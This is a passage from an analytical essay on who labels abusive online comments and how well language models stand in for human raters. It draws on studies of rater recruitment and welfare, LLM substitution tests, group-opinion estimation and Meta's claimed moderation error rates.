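Adding annotators from a particular group requires finding its members. Dataset curators interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) had trouble recruiting diverse raters, partly because some countries may forbid questions about certain personal attributes. Where a project can ask, some people will lie to get the work. If a group makes up 2% of a crowdwork site and 3% of everyone else falsely claims to belong to it, about 60% of the people who pass the screening will be impostors. Recruiting through community organisations avoids many of these false claims but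 tends to reach people who are more active or more educated than the rest of the group.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting datasets, asks projects to record whether some perspectives should have priority and how the project sought out those perspectives. Such records help outsiders judge a jury, but too much detail can expose the jurors. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, made background questions optional and reported sensitive answers only in aggregate because its panels were small. The conflict is sharper in jury learning, where the interface displays each juror's background and all of their labels. Gordon and colleagues suggest making a version public so that anyone can test different juries. That version would have to hide individual records, and it should reject juror descriptions that fit only a few people.

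Labelling abusive comments can harm raters. Participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026), a study with queer communities, noted that even minor abuse can add up to anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. A target-group rule concentrates this exposure on the group's members. Suppose 20 of a project's 1,000 raters belong to a group, and 1,000 comments about that group need five labels each. If all the raters share the work, each labels five comments, but if only the group's members do it, each labels 250 comments about their own group, many of them abusive. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from target communities but warn against shifting the burden of moderation onto the people whom the content hurts most.

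Predicted votes can reduce this burden, because a rater who labels 200 comments once can sit on any number of simulated juries, but each rater should know about this use and agree to it. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, and the answers have since been used to model jurors in one system and moderators in a simulation. Language and slurs also change, so a platform would need new labels from time to time.

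Annotators should be paid for the distress the work causes as well as for their time. *Activating the Annotator* paid participants 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, and several disclosed painful experiences such as discrimination or insecure immigration status. The study limited the length of these conversations, didn't press people on sensitive answers and ended with a wind-down. It recommends that projects treat emotional labour as a burden on workers. Raters for *GENDIS* could take breaks, mark a comment "unsure" and contact the researchers about distressing cases.

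Participants in *Queering the Audits* pointed out that queer raters in hostile regions may put themselves in danger by saying why a comment upset them, which can keep them from using such support. A project can let raters skip any comment without giving a reason and still pay them for it.

Members of a group can also have a say in the project beyond their labels. For *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of posts in Hindi, Tamil and English for research on online gender-based violence, most of the raters were involved in gender and sexuality research and activism in India. Sixteen of the original 20 stayed to the end, and all of them are co-authors of the paper except one who asked to remain anonymous. Public credit suits people who already campaign in public, but it could endanger a rater who hasn't come out.

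## When language models supply the labels

A large language model can label a comment within seconds and spare people from reading it, so projects increasingly use one instead of recruiting raters. It can take four roles, each of which still depends on human judgement at some stage.

| Role of the model | What it supplies | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rater | One vote among several | The other votes, and the check on whether the model belongs on the panel |
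| Replacement for the crowd | Every label | The labelling rules, and a sample of human labels to check the model |
| Simulated group member | An estimate of how a group would rate a comment | The choice of group, and real members' ratings to check the estimate |
| Moderator | A decision under a written policy | The policy, the test labels and some appeals |

### One vote on the panel

If 20% of a rater pool would flag a coded insult as toxic, the majority label from three human raters will be "toxic" 10.4% of the time. If a model that always gives the pool's usual answer replaces one of them, both remaining raters have to flag the comment, and the figure drops to 4%. A model that recognises the code and votes "toxic" raises it to 36%, since only one human then has to flag the comment. Because the same model votes on every comment, its single vote can greatly affect the labels across the dataset.

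In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes over many random samples of the items. The model passes if the test can rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss greater than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). If the human alpha is 0.70, the lowest acceptable alpha is 0.67. If it is 0.20, the lowest acceptable alpha is 0.12, so a worse substitute can pass on tasks where people disagree more.

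Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. No model passed on the dataset Measuring Hate Speech.

Adding the model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt. Higher agreement is a good sign if the raters were making random mistakes, but in descriptive labelling it can be a warning sign, because a model that always sides with the majority also raises agreement. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of raters, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

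A model can pass a test against a whole pool of real raters and still fail it for a group within that pool. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for conversational AI, four models passed against the whole pool. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups. Three of the four models failed for Latinx raters, and only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed for every group. A failure doesn't prove that a model misrepresents a group, since a model also fails when the result is too uncertain. But a pass against the whole pool can't show that a model represents everyone in it. Testing by group requires at least three raters from the group on each item, which few moderation datasets have.

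### In place of the crowd

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) covers 14 labelling tasks from political science, such as spotting negative campaigning. Thirteen models and the three authors, all doctoral students, applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. The students didn't discuss difficult cases, so they had no information that the models lacked.

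On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61. All but the oldest model had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with the students were between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers who labelled some of the texts agreed with the students less than the models did.

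The models and the students mostly disagreed about the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, when two students agreed about a text, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time. When the two differed, the models matched the third only 66% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also measured disagreement among the models as

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the 13 models that answer "yes". The measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. It averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split.

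An 11–2 vote among the models scores 0.26, so even on texts that divided the students, the models were on average about that united. A project that took the models' majority label would see a fairly decisive result on texts where three careful people had split two to one.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model disagrees with a human label, the model isn't necessarily wrong. For one task, they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases, which raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small ones got worse. This result fits prescriptive labelling, where better rules can settle a dispute.

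The conclusion is harder to apply to hate speech, because the political texts didn't require raters to judge harm to their own group. A coded insult doesn't look ambiguous to someone who doesn't suspect a code, so if every model and every student misses it, they all agree on the wrong label. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a random sample, then review the texts on which models disagree. The random sample is essential for finding unanimous errors, but it has to be large. If one post in 200 contains the insult, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of including none.

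For texts that remain ambiguous, one proposal is to report a range. If 20 of 100 posts clearly break a rule and another 10 could go either way, the share of violations is between 20% and 30%. This works for measuring how common hate speech is, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with the 10 ambiguous posts.

### Estimating what a group thinks

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to estimate what share of a group would call a comment toxic. The model relies on whatever it learned about the group in training, whereas jury learning predicts votes from real raters' earlier labels.

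*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models and people estimate a group's toxicity ratings of 120 online comments. On average, 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own ratings of each comment. The researchers counted the share of each group that chose "toxic" or "very toxic" as the right answer. Other people and a range of language models then guessed that share without seeing the ratings.

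For all three groups, a single estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison had a lower average squared error than one person's guess. The people tended to guess too low. A single model estimate of women's views was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

That comparison is a fairly weak test. If 60% of women consider a comment toxic, each woman's rating counts as either 0% or 100%. The average of n ratings has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4/n), which is 24 percentage points for four women. A model can therefore be as accurate as four raters on this comment and still predict the wrong majority. But many moderation projects use three to five raters, so their estimates are no better.

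Amin and colleagues divide the expected squared error of an average of k guesses into three parts:

error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Averaging more guesses reduces the errors that vary independently from one guess to the next, but not systematic error or errors the guesses share. People's guesses vary widely, so averaging them helps at first. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so asking it again adds little.

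Consistency can also hide a systematic error. The base version of Gemma-3-12B gave estimates with a variance of 0.033 and a systematic error of about one percentage point for women's views. The instruction-tuned version had a variance of 0.001 but a systematic error of about ten points. The instruction-tuned version was more accurate on a single try, but a developer who took its consistent answers as evidence of accuracy would be misled.

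The models had the greatest advantage when the group was broad, the project could afford few raters, and the human guessers came from outside the group. They did worse on smaller and more specific groups. On DICES-350, all 16 models had higher error for college-educated women than for college-educated people as a whole, and higher error still for college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people as a whole. Small groups also give noisier ratings to test against, so part of the higher error may not come from the models.

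A low average error can also come from giving the same estimate for every group. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates rose and fell with the real differences between groups. When people judged their own groups, predicted and actual differences between men and non-binary people correlated at 0.31. The correlations were significantly lower, between 0.05 and 0.08, for three models that wrote out their reasoning. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people. Even the human correlation for men and non-binary people is weak, so neither people's estimates nor models' are a dependable guide to how a minority group differs on a particular comment.

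Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often shifted models from estimating people's reactions to applying a definition of toxicity. This helped models whose first estimates were too high and hurt those whose first estimates were too low. For a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3-32B's written reasoning treated non-binary people as unaffected because the insult was aimed at men. The model estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, but the actual figure was 89%.

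These estimates are also averages. Community members in the reclaimed-slur study disagreed with one another, and a reader can't tell from a single percentage who dissented or why. Asking a model to answer as individual members hasn't solved this. Amin and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which describing a person's demographics in the prompt didn't reliably improve predictions of individual judgements. They add that affected people may have a right to take part in a decision even when a model estimates their average view more accurately.

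### Overconfidence about offensive language

Moderators could at least identify contested comments if a model reported how divided people are. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tasks, one of which used 9,649 posts, each labelled offensive or not by five raters. The study used two small models, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.1, each with eight billion parameters. The models gave a label and a confidence between 0.5 and 1.

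In the table, accuracy means agreement with the majority label. Distance is the average gap between the probability the model assigns to the label "offensive" and the share of raters who chose it.

| | Accuracy, Qwen | Distance, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama | Distance, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.5% | 0.269 | 68.3% | 0.316 |
| Trained on majority labels | 81.7% | 0.196 | 81.8% | 0.240 |
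| Trained on the raters' split | 83.6% | 0.160 | 83.3% | 0.169 |

Training on majority labels made the models much more accurate, but many of their probabilities were close to 0 or 1 even where raters disagreed. The method in the last row first trains the model to output a label, a reason and a confidence that reflects how the raters split. It then uses reinforcement learning, where part of the reward is 1 minus the gap between the model's confidence in a label and the share of raters who chose it. If three of five raters call a post offensive, this part of the reward is 0.65 when the model gives "offensive" 95% confidence and 1 when it gives 60%.

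The trained models still misjudged the split among raters by 16 or 17 percentage points on average. Their explanations also call for caution, because the models learned from examples that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the majority label and the split. Those examples give plausible reasons for disagreement rather than the raters' own. A moderator who reads that a post "may be sarcastic" might dismiss an objection that had nothing to do with sarcasm. Larger models may behave differently from these two.

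### Nine voters and one set of labels

Developers often combine several language models, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used nine voters to classify German tweets from a right-wing extremist network. Their system won all four parts of the competition, which covered calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and defamation.

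For each part, the nine voters formed three branches of three, and the majority of the nine votes decided the label. Any two branches differed in the language model, the training method or the set of classes. Voters within a branch shared all three and differed only in which fifth of the training data they left out, so any two of them had three quarters of their training examples in common.

The nine voters' alpha was 0.825 on calls to action but only 0.142 on attacks on the democratic order. For the second task, one branch was trained only on tweets that criticised or attacked the state, so its three voters could never output "nothing", the correct label for 87% of the training tweets. They were bound to disagree with the other six on most tweets, so the low alpha doesn't mean that nearly every tweet was ambiguous. Steigerwald and colleagues wanted this disagreement because the branch helped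 the system find rare classes.

Alpha among models therefore partly measures how similar their design and training are. A high alpha can mean that a tweet is clear, or that every voter learned the same mistake. All nine voters learned from the same human-labelled dataset. If its labels mark a coded insult as harmless, all nine can learn to do the same, as can the classifiers in an ensemble filter. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the competition score counts the unanimous error as correct.

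Under the formula from Amin and colleagues, averaging nine estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Alpha can't reveal this correlation because it counts agreement on right and wrong answers alike. Choosing models from different companies may help, but in the experiments by Amin and colleagues it reduced errors only modestly, and mixtures often did worse than the best single model.

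### Meta's error rate

When a language model applies a written policy directly, human labels matter mainly for testing its decisions. Meta is moving much of its moderation to such models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI already did half of the company's content review in June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, also from June, that Meta wanted language models to handle more than 90% of review work for certain content formats by the end of the year.

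In November, Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems made "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement along with complaints from Meta employees, who said the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reproduces a Guardian passage describing teams that had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

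Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 90 mistakes in widely used languages and 10 in other languages. If the new system makes 20% fewer mistakes in the widely used languages and 50% more in the others, it makes 72 and 15, for a total of 87. That is 13% fewer mistakes overall, even though speakers of the less widely used languages get worse decisions.

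The statement also doesn't give the human error rate, so the improvement could be from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. It doesn't define a mistake either. The closest explanation is in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), published months before the 13% figure. In it, Meta says it compares its systems' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and uses a system only after it consistently does better than existing methods. People still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

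If the later tests worked the same way, the experienced reviewers' labels determined what counted as a mistake. Suppose a test has 1,000 posts, 50 of which contain a coded insult that the policy bans. The experienced reviewers don't know the code and mark all 50 as harmless. A few of the ordinary reviewers recognise the insult, so as a group they remove ten of the 50. They also make 90 mistakes on the other posts. The model leaves all 50 up and makes 87 mistakes on the other posts.

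| Label that counts as correct for the 50 insults | Human mistakes | Model mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, as the experienced reviewers marked them | 100 | 87 |
| Violating, as the policy requires | 130 | 137 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than people when scored against the experienced reviewers' labels, but 5% more when scored against the correct labels. Both tests score the same decisions, but the first counts the ten correct removals as human errors.

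Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, which its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* defines as the share of removals that were correct. This measure depends on the same choice of reference label, and it covers only removed posts, so a coded insult that stays up can't lower it. Outsiders could judge the 13% claim better if Meta published the number of wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and target group, and how often its experienced reviewers disagreed with one another.
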